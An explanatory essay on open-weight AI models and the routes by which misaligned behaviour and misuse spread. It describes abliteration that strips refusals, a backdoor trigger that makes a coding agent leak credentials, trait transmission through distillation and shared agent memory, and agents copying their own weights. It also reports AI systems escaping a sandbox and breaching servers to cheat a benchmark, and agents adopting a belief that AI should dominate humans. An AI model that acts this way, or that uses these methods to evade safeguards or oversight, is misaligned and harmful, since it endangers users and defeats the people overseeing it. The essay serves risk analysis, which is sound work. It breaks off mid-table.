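# How the Availability of Open-Weight Models Affects the Spread of Misaligned AI Behaviour

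## Open weights, misaligned behaviour and the routes by which it can spread

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, alter and pass on. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and two models that OpenAI published in August 2025, though OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service run by its provider. Much of the argument over open weights concerns misuse, in which a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. A separate worry is misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts toward a goal that its operator and user did not ask for and would not endorse. If one system starts to act this way, others might come to do the same, and whether public weights make this more likely depends a good deal on the route by which the behaviour spreads.

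### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that combines them with an input text to predict what text should follow. Training sets these billions of numbers through many small adjustments, and whatever the model has learned is stored in them. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can therefore run the model.

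Besides running it, that person can fine-tune, merge or compress it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new data, which changes its weights; a law firm might do this to get better contract drafts. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them. Compression stores each number less precisely, or drops the numbers that matter least, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Each method produces a derived model, which its maker can then upload for others. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that all three can weaken a model's protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact, according to a summary of their joint guidance in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A company that tests a derived model only on the work it wants done could easily miss the weakened protections.

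A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful output or action. Developers either train it into the model, so that the model refuses certain requests, or place it around the model, as with a filter that screens inputs and outputs. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". This is about right for filters, since anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. It is too strong for trained refusals, which are part of the downloaded weights and remain until someone removes them. Some people do remove them, by editing a copy's parameters so that it no longer refuses requests, and the result is called an "abliterated" model.

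Openness also comes in degrees. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish seven levels of access. Leaving out models that no outsider can use, and grouping the rest, gives four (an API is an interface through which other software sends requests to the model):

| Access | Example | Can outsiders change the weights? | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
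|---|---|---|---|
| App or API only | Claude 4 | No | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | GPT-5 | Yes, on the provider's servers | Yes |
| Open weights | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Yes | No |
| Weights, training data and code | BLOOM | Yes | No |

Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. Meta, for example, publishes Llama's weights and the code to run them under a restrictive licence, but does not release the training code. This matters for misaligned behaviour because people who download an open-weight model can test what it does but usually cannot look up what its developer trained it on.

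Closed models that customers can fine-tune, as in the second row, share a risk with open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning through an API can also override a hosted model's safety training. But the customer never holds the weights, and the provider still hosts the altered model and can switch it off.

### What the developer gives up

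Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model, block particular users, make everyone install an update, or recall the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded. Users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

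Sites like Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. More determined users can look for a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open weights that had more than 270 signatories by early August, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose a prohibition, partly because outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults. Anthropic, the best-known sceptic among the large developers, doesn't ask for a ban either. It wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

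Closed weights can also be stolen. A thief who copied them would have everything an open release gives, and perhaps a stronger model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

### Misuse, misaligned behaviour and the overlap

Misuse differs from misaligned behaviour in that the person running the system wants the harm. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This was misuse because those users wanted the help. Anthropic found it, banned the accounts and reported them, and CBS News notes that all of these steps depended on the model running on Anthropic's own system. An abliterated model that writes malware for a criminal is also misuse, because it does what its user asks.

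The clearest recent case of misaligned behaviour did not depend on open weights, because the models involved were closed. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox (a sealed-off environment meant to keep them away from real systems), exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's production servers. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to break in. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), they were trying to cheat a benchmark. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation after the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

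Misuse and misaligned behaviour overlap when somebody deliberately trains a model toward a harmful goal and publishes it for others to use. Using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When they ran the model in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the trigger caused it to hand over the project's credentials. If a criminal uploaded such a model under a plausible name, the criminal would be misusing a model that worked as planned, but a company that downloaded it in good faith would experience misaligned behaviour, because it never wanted its credentials sent anywhere. The researchers say in the Help Net Security article that "almost nothing you run today would notice". This was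 a demonstration with no real victims, but the same method works for goals other than stealing credentials.

It is hard to say how common any of this is outside the laboratory. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. Some of that documentation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see what happens on their own services. Nobody can observe models running on private machines in the same way, so the record probably understates the share of criminal use that involves open-weight models, by an unknown amount.

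### Agents, memory and models that teach models

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop over many steps. At each step, the model's output triggers an action, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six agents share one software project. Each agent runs for 30 turns, during which it takes subtasks from a common queue, reads and writes files, runs commands and can message the others directly. A model can work only with the text currently in front of it (its context), which is wiped when a session ends. Each agent therefore also has a file named MEMORY.md, which serves as persistent memory, meaning notes or files that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones.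 The researchers planted an ideology in one agent and then checked the others' memory files for signs that they had taken it up.

Misaligned behaviour can be stored in the memory file as well as in the weights. Behaviour learned in training is copied whenever the weights are copied. The memory file is text that an agent reads at the start of each session, so it can cause misaligned behaviour even if the weights are ordinary, and another agent can pick up the same behaviour by reading the same text.

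Text produced by one model can also change another model's weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and developers use it widely because it improves a model at low cost. The student can also learn traits that are unrelated to the content of those outputs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a procedure for testing this, which follows earlier work by Alex Cloud and colleagues. The experimenters instruct a teacher to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls, then fine-tune a student on what remains, starting from the same original model as the teacher. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference, though it was fine-tuned only on numbers. A preference for owls is harmless, but if a harmful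 trait were passed on in the same way, a developer who inspected the data would find no sign of it.

### Copying and transmission

"Spread" can mean two things, and the difference affects both how fast a problem grows and what could stop it.

Copying increases the number of flawed systems when people or programs make more instances of the same one. The instances need not interact. If ten thousand companies install a model with a backdoor, there are ten thousand backdoored systems, and repairing the flaw means reaching every copy. Tse and colleagues note that a single modification can in this way expose many users to a compromised model.

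Transmission occurs when one system acquires the behaviour from another through a message, a shared file or training data. The two systems may run on different models. This kind of spread depends on contact, and the terms used to describe it come from epidemiology. The transmission probability is the chance that one contact with an affected agent makes another agent adopt the behaviour and become able to pass it on. The reproduction number is the average number of other agents to which one affected agent passes the behaviour. An agent that meets ten unaffected others, with a transmission probability of 5%, has a reproduction number of 0.5. Ten such agents would affect about five more, those five would affect two or three, and the outbreak would end at around twenty in total. Spread keeps growing only if the reproduction number is above one, so defenders can stop it without reaching every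 agent if they make contacts rare or ineffective enough to bring the number below one.

### Six routes

Misaligned behaviour, or the means of causing it, could reach further systems in six ways:

1. Somebody strips a model's safeguards or trains it toward a harmful goal, and other people download the modified copy.
2. A derived model inherits a flaw from the model it came from, or acquires a new one during fine-tuning, merging or compression.
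3. One model writes text that becomes another model's training data, and a trait passes along with the text.
4. Agents pass a goal or belief to one another through messages or shared memory.
5. Many systems built on one model fail on the same input or at the same time, which engineers call correlated failure.
6. An agent copies its own weights and software to another machine and starts itself there.

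Modified copies require open or stolen weights, because only someone who has the weights can edit them freely and pass them on. Derived models mostly require them too. A customer can damage a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning API, but can't merge the result with another model or give the weights to anyone else.

Traits can pass from one model to another through training data even when neither model has open weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), whose title refers to a low-compute method of fine-tuning, reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's API, as well as in an open-weight Qwen model. The teacher and student in these experiments start from the same model. Open weights plausibly make this condition easier to meet, because a popular open-weight model gives unconnected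 developers the same starting point.

Spread through messages and shared memory depends less on open weights than spread by any other route. When Papadopoulos and colleagues seeded a team of agents with the belief that AI systems should dominate humans, the belief took hold in agents running on the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, and also on Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash. It did not take hold in agents running on the three Claude and GPT models they tested.

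Correlated failure also happens with closed models, and the signatories of the Microsoft letter cite this as a reason not to rely on a few of them. But the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas a flaw in an open-weight model persists in each product until that product's developer installs the update.

An agent needs access to its own weights to copy itself in full. If the weights are public, it can download them, while an agent running on a closed model would first have to steal them from the provider. Without the weights, it could still copy its instructions and tools and keep calling the provider's service, but the provider can cut off that access. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, although the easier access to weights seems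 a strong reason to expect that it would. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, develops open-weight models. They also warn that developers cannot observe what happens to a model after release, so such evidence might be slow to surface.

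## How the added risk of an open release is estimated

Debates over whether to publish a model's weights are mostly about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already make possible. A model that gives instructions for picking a lock adds very little if a web search turns up the same instructions. Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on what the release is compared with. The best-known estimates deal with misuse, and misaligned behaviour needs a somewhat different calculation.

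### The method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, laid out six steps, borrowing from the way security specialists model threats to computer systems:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences already in place, such as spam filters or criminal law.
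4. Look for evidence that open models add harm beyond the existing level and in spite of those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues tried this on two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed inputs until something breaks, and the researchers knew of no case of criminals succeeding with an open model. Defenders could run the same searches, with better access to their own systems than an attacker has. The researchers considered the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no skill produce them on a laptop, where no provider can refuse the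 request.

The low estimate for software flaws dates from early 2024 and is of little use for deciding about a release now. It depended on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. But it helped to develop exploits without any pushback, The Decoder reports.

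Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the harm. They acknowledged that their own method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### A calculation for misuse

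Suppose that criminals attempt some attack 1,000 times a year and that 8% of attempts, or 80, succeed with existing tools. With a newly released model, 10%, or 100, would succeed. The release therefore adds 20 successful attacks, even though the attackers used the new model in all 100, because 80 would have succeeded without it.

These numbers are invented, and in practice both percentages are guesses. When one is subtracted from the other, their errors can add up. If each percentage could be two points too high or too low, the true effect could be anywhere from 20 fewer successes to 60 more.

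The number of attempts may change too. If a cheap, private model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and 10% succeed, there will be 150 successes, 70 more than without the release. Tests of a model's capability help estimate the success rate but are almost no help in estimating how many people will try. Defenders can also use the model to close security holes. If they close enough that only 7% of the original 1,000 attempts succeed, the release has prevented 10 successful attacks.

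When developers compare each release only with the one before, they can miss how much risk has accumulated. Once the new model is out, the success rate is 10%, and the next developer measures from there. A model that raises it to 12% again adds only 20 successful attacks a year. After five such releases, the rate is 18% and there are 100 more successful attacks a year than at the start, though each developer could truthfully report having added 20. OpenAI's researchers and Tse and colleagues both warn about this accumulation.

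When the company Thinking Machines assessed Inkling, an open-weight model it released in 2026, it asked whether the model would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It concluded that Inkling probably would not, partly because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas. This may well be right, but the fifth developer in the example could make the same argument. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harm easier.

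Tse and colleagues suggest calibrating precautions to the strongest closed models instead. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, and one well below them would get a lighter check. This stops developers from using each other's open releases as an excuse. But the strongest closed models also improve, so a model well below them this year might have led the field two years ago. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that marginal-risk results can mislead because a shared baseline is often hard to establish.

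### A calculation for misaligned behaviour

The risk of misaligned behaviour can be estimated by counting runs of the model, since there is no attacker whose attempts could be counted. If a model fails once per million runs and people run it a million times a day, it will fail once a day whether its weights are open or closed, so publishing the weights does not in itself add failures.

Openness matters if it changes the number of runs, the failure rate, or the share of failures that somebody catches and corrects before they do harm:

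$$H = N \times p \times (1 - c)$$

$H$ is the number of harmful failures a day, $N$ the number of runs, $p$ the chance that a run fails, and $c$ the share of failures caught in time. The table shows the effect on $H$ of changing $N$, $p$ and $c$ one at a time and then together, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Runs a day | Failures per million runs | Share caught | Harmful failures a day |
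|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Low prices triple the use | 3 million | 1 | 0% | 3 |
| Fine-tuning weakens safety training | 1 million | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| A provider monitors its own service | 1 million | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Independent users catch some failures | 1 million | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| More use, weaker training, some failures caught | 3 million | 5 | 50% | 7.5 |

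The last row has 75 times as many harmful failures as the monitored service, even though no single change is larger than fivefold. The direction of each change is debatable. If users switch from a closed model to an open one, the total number of runs stays the same. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training, but a company might also fine-tune a model to make it more reliable at one narrow task. And a provider that can monitor its service may do so badly.

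Catching a flaw early helps only if the correction reaches users. Suppose a flaw causes one failure a day until someone removes it. In a closed model, the provider notices after 60 days and fixes it for everyone, so there are 60 failures. In an open model, outside researchers notice after 10 days and the developer publishes a corrected version at once. If half the use moves to that version, the rest still produces a failure every two days, for a total of about 188 by the end of the year. If 95% moves, the total is about 28. In this example, the open model has fewer failures than the closed one if more than about 86% of its use moves to the corrected version.

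No one seems to have good estimates of these quantities for real models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. The formula assumes that each failure stays where it happened, so it underestimates the risk if one agent can pass the behaviour to another.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing and could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

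They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost none and kept its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.

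The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it, or wording requests to get around its refusals. This assumes that attackers can bypass o3's safeguards. If the safeguards do stop some of them, people gain more from an open model of similar ability than the comparison suggests.

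On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though some of its leads were too small to distinguish from noise. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with a browser. The cyber training barely helped, and the model still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints.

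OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk small. It is probably smaller than their comparison suggests, because they did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools, so those models could probably do more harm than their scores indicate.

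But the test can't show what the same weights will do inside better software. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser, which anyone can add. In the cyber tests, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Better software might fix those problems. The researchers tried letting the model choose among several possible next steps, along with a few other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. They still list their basic tools as a limitation, since other teams have done better with software that tracks progress and hands tasks to subordinate agents. OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss, so people will be able to run the weights it tested in 2025 with any better software built later.

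An attacker can also improve the odds of success by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. That many tries is practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

The researchers also did not look for misaligned behaviour. They measured how much the model could do for a malicious user, and they left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below the threshold. Even for the risks it covers, a test like this is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

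### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The gap looks larger for hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. These estimates are close enough to treat the lag as about half a year, but a difference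 of a month or two means little because the tests and models differ.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that open models' lag of about six months behind the leading closed models limits the danger of an AI takeover. If the leading closed models are aligned and an open model later turns out not to be, the stronger closed models will have had six months to warn people and help them prepare. This argument depends heavily on the closed models being aligned, and the essay is clear that nobody yet knows how to align AI.

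Whether a six-month lag gives defenders enough time depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose defenders start work when a closed model first shows a dangerous capability, and open models match it $L$ months later. If the defence takes $D$ months, people are exposed for $D - L$ months, or not at all if $D$ is less than $L$. With a six-month lag, a software patch that takes three months arrives in time. A vaccine programme that takes two years leaves an 18-month gap, and shortening the lag to four months widens that gap to 20 months. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that the shrinking lag gives cyber defenders less time to prepare. The lost time would matter most for defences that take about half a year.

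The essay treats misuse as a greater concern than takeover but argues that governments will probably act after the first small disaster. Its main point is that a ban then could still stop the next, more dangerous models, though it wouldn't remove those already in circulation. The essay concedes that bioterrorist attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so a small disaster might not come first.

None of this much affects the everyday failures in the second calculation. A model six months behind the frontier can delete the wrong files as easily as a newer one, perhaps more easily, and the number of harmful failures depends on how many people run the model and who monitors it.

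### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The release of Kimi K3 led to a public dispute over policy. It came close to the leading US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), while the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying US research through distillation. On 24 July a large group of companies, including NVIDIA, Meta, Google and OpenAI, published an open letter on Microsoft's site urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

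Much of the letter is about economics. Its signatories say that open weights let firms and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, keep the market competitive and free customers from depending on one provider. On safety, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue for outside scrutiny, since closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

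Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later and agreed with the economic points. Writing for Anthropic, he said that developers lose control over open weights, which could raise the risk of both misuse and serious alignment problems. But he said that stopping US businesses from using such models would not reduce these risks, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate US businesses.

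He disagreed with the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he said a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. He would settle such questions by testing models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

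Both sides have money at stake, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services used to run open ones. Amodei's argument seems stronger on biology, where a defence takes longer than the lag. The signatories have a better case on software, where the defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it, if users install the fix.

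### Open models in defence

The signatories' best recent example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 breach. The company turned to open-weight models when closed ones blocked its work. CBS News does not report how much the open models contributed.

Benefits can also be estimated at the margin, by asking what Hugging Face could have done without open weights. It needed a capable model that would not refuse, and a closed provider could in principle supply one to an investigator it trusts. Anthropic did something similar when it gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences. But a company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply for access, and it can use open weights without permission, so the added benefit in this case was probably speed and independence.

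In other examples from Thinking Machines, the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI turned gpt-oss into classifiers that check text against a safety policy. By inspecting and altering open-weight models, researchers have also learned how shallow trained refusals are. That knowledge helps people strengthen safeguards or remove them. For misaligned behaviour, outside study increases the share of failures caught, which is $c$ in the formula above.

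### Missing evidence on loss of control

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues leave out systemic risk and loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond anyone's ability to stop it, on the grounds that evidence is lacking. They cite no study that found no difference between open and closed release.

Finding no evidence of an effect is a reason to doubt it if a real effect would probably have produced some. Suppose someone starts by thinking it 50% likely that openness makes loss of control worse. If a real effect had a 90% chance of producing clear evidence by now, finding none should lower the estimate to about 9%. If that chance was 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

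The second case seems closer to the truth, since developers can't see what happens to an open model after release, and Tse and colleagues themselves call the methods for monitoring it underdeveloped. Few people have looked, either. Kapoor and colleagues set AI takeover aside in a footnote as speculative, and OpenAI's test covered only biology and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines, however, had the testing organisation Apollo Research check Inkling for scheming and sabotage, and reports no added risk compared with existing open-weight models. But comparing one open model with others can't show whether openness itself affects the risk.

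The framework also gives reasons to expect that it does. Tse and colleagues count a model's own misalignment among the possible sources of harm, and they write that open weights widen the threat from every category of source they list. Under accidents, they describe how flaws in a few widely used base models, such as an ability to game monitoring after deployment, could cause correlated and cascading failures. These failures seem to differ from systemic risk only in name.

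Their choice has some justification, since a framework that developers are supposed to follow can't cover every conceivable danger, and the best-known case of AI systems escaping control in 2026, the Hugging Face breach, involved closed models. But closed models are also the most capable, and their providers watch them closely, so the first well-documented cases would probably involve them even if open models posed the greater risk. Better evidence would come from studying a model that its developer both hosts and releases with open weights, and comparing how often it fails in each setting and how many of the failures are detected.

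## Removal of safeguards and misuse of modified copies

Evidence on deliberate misuse is patchy, but better than evidence on loss of control. Several organisations have tested how readily current open-weight models help with attacks. Anyone can find modified copies that no longer refuse harmful requests, but it is much harder to find out what people do with them.

### Why refusals come off

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developer later trains it, on far less data, to refuse certain requests. This training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain the chemistry of a nerve agent may still have that knowledge in its weights.

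Someone with a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing requests, or edit the parameters on which refusal depends, as in abliteration. The model doesn't have to learn any chemistry or hacking in either case, which keeps the cost down. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make tampering more laborious.

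Removing refusals seems to do little damage to a model's other abilities. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used abliteration to remove refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The process took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400, according to the article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* on the Japanese technology site @IT. The modified copy refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of requests on three standard sets of harmful requests. It did as well as the original on science tests, and its score fell by only a few percent on some of the cyber tests.

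People who download a model's weights don't have to remove the provider's filters, because the filters run on the provider's computers and do not come with the weights. The developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but nobody has to run it. Casper and colleagues still think publishing one can be very valuable, presumably for companies that want a filter in their products.

Closed models' safeguards fail too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report* update that preceded the 2026 edition, found that skilled attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. On a hosted service, though, each failed attempt gives the provider an opportunity to notice and close the account, whereas no provider monitors attempts on a private computer.

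### How one modified copy reaches many people

In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story carried by WXXI News, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that removing a model's refusals was once a job for a senior employee at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. New tools automate the process, which can take as little as a few minutes. Schwartz is presumably referring to small models, given how much processor time Anthropic used on GLM-5.3.

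Most people who want a modified copy can download one that someone else has made. One person removes the model's refusals and uploads the result, another compresses it to run on an ordinary computer, and a third uploads the smaller version under a new name. Thousands more can then install it like any other program. Only the person who made the modification needed to know how to do it or had to pay for it. If 1,000 people download a copy that cost $4,400 to make, the cost is $4.40 per download.

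Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. An abliterated GLM-5.3 would need enormous computing power to run at a workable level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Compression lowers that requirement, but heavy compression somewhat reduces a model's ability.

People also share ways of getting round a closed model's refusals, but the provider can block a method once it notices it. An abliterated copy of an open-weight model works for as long as anyone keeps the file.

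People who download a modified copy of a model are trusting the strangers who changed and shared it. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, which creates more chances for someone to introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor like the one ProjectDiscovery demonstrated.

A modified copy can also behave badly in ways nobody planned. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully encourage users who bring up violence, with replies such as "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". He worries about the effect on isolated people. If such a person wants information and the model also encourages them, the result is partly misuse and partly misaligned behaviour.

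### What the number of modified copies can and can't measure

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News. Later in 2026, CBS News searched the site for "abliterated" and found more than 8,000. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. This may be an exaggeration, but it is probably close to true for popular models.

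These figures are counts of listings. If one person abliterates a model and uploads it in five sizes, and three others each re-upload all five, Hugging Face will have 20 listings for one modification. A search for the word also misses copies that had their refusals removed by another method or were uploaded under another label, such as "uncensored". NCITE's researchers found that abliterated models outnumber those other copies on Hugging Face. The tenfold growth is good evidence that removing refusals has become easier and more popular, but it doesn't measure how many people use the modified models.

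Download figures for abliterated copies would help a little, but neither news report gives a total, and the figure that Casper and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120b covers only OpenAI's original. Even an exact total would be hard to interpret, because a company's servers may download the same file every time they start, while copies passed on privately are not counted. The harm done with each copy is also likely to vary widely. A thousand people might try a copy out of curiosity and do no damage, while one fraudster could use a single copy to write a million scam emails.

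Many users have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of one popular tool for removing safeguards defended it to NPR, arguing that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and that a very small group of companies should not decide what is acceptable. His argument has some force for requests that are legal but awkward, but much less for instructions that could help someone kill many people.

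### Tests of open models as released

Much of the recent testing concerns two Z.AI models, GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and GLM-5.3 (released in August). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers applied the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI also set it ten tasks that required turning a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working exploit, and it refused none of them.

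In tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

The security company Irregular ran the released version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical, according to The Straits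 Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Tester | Model | Requests or tasks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Most |
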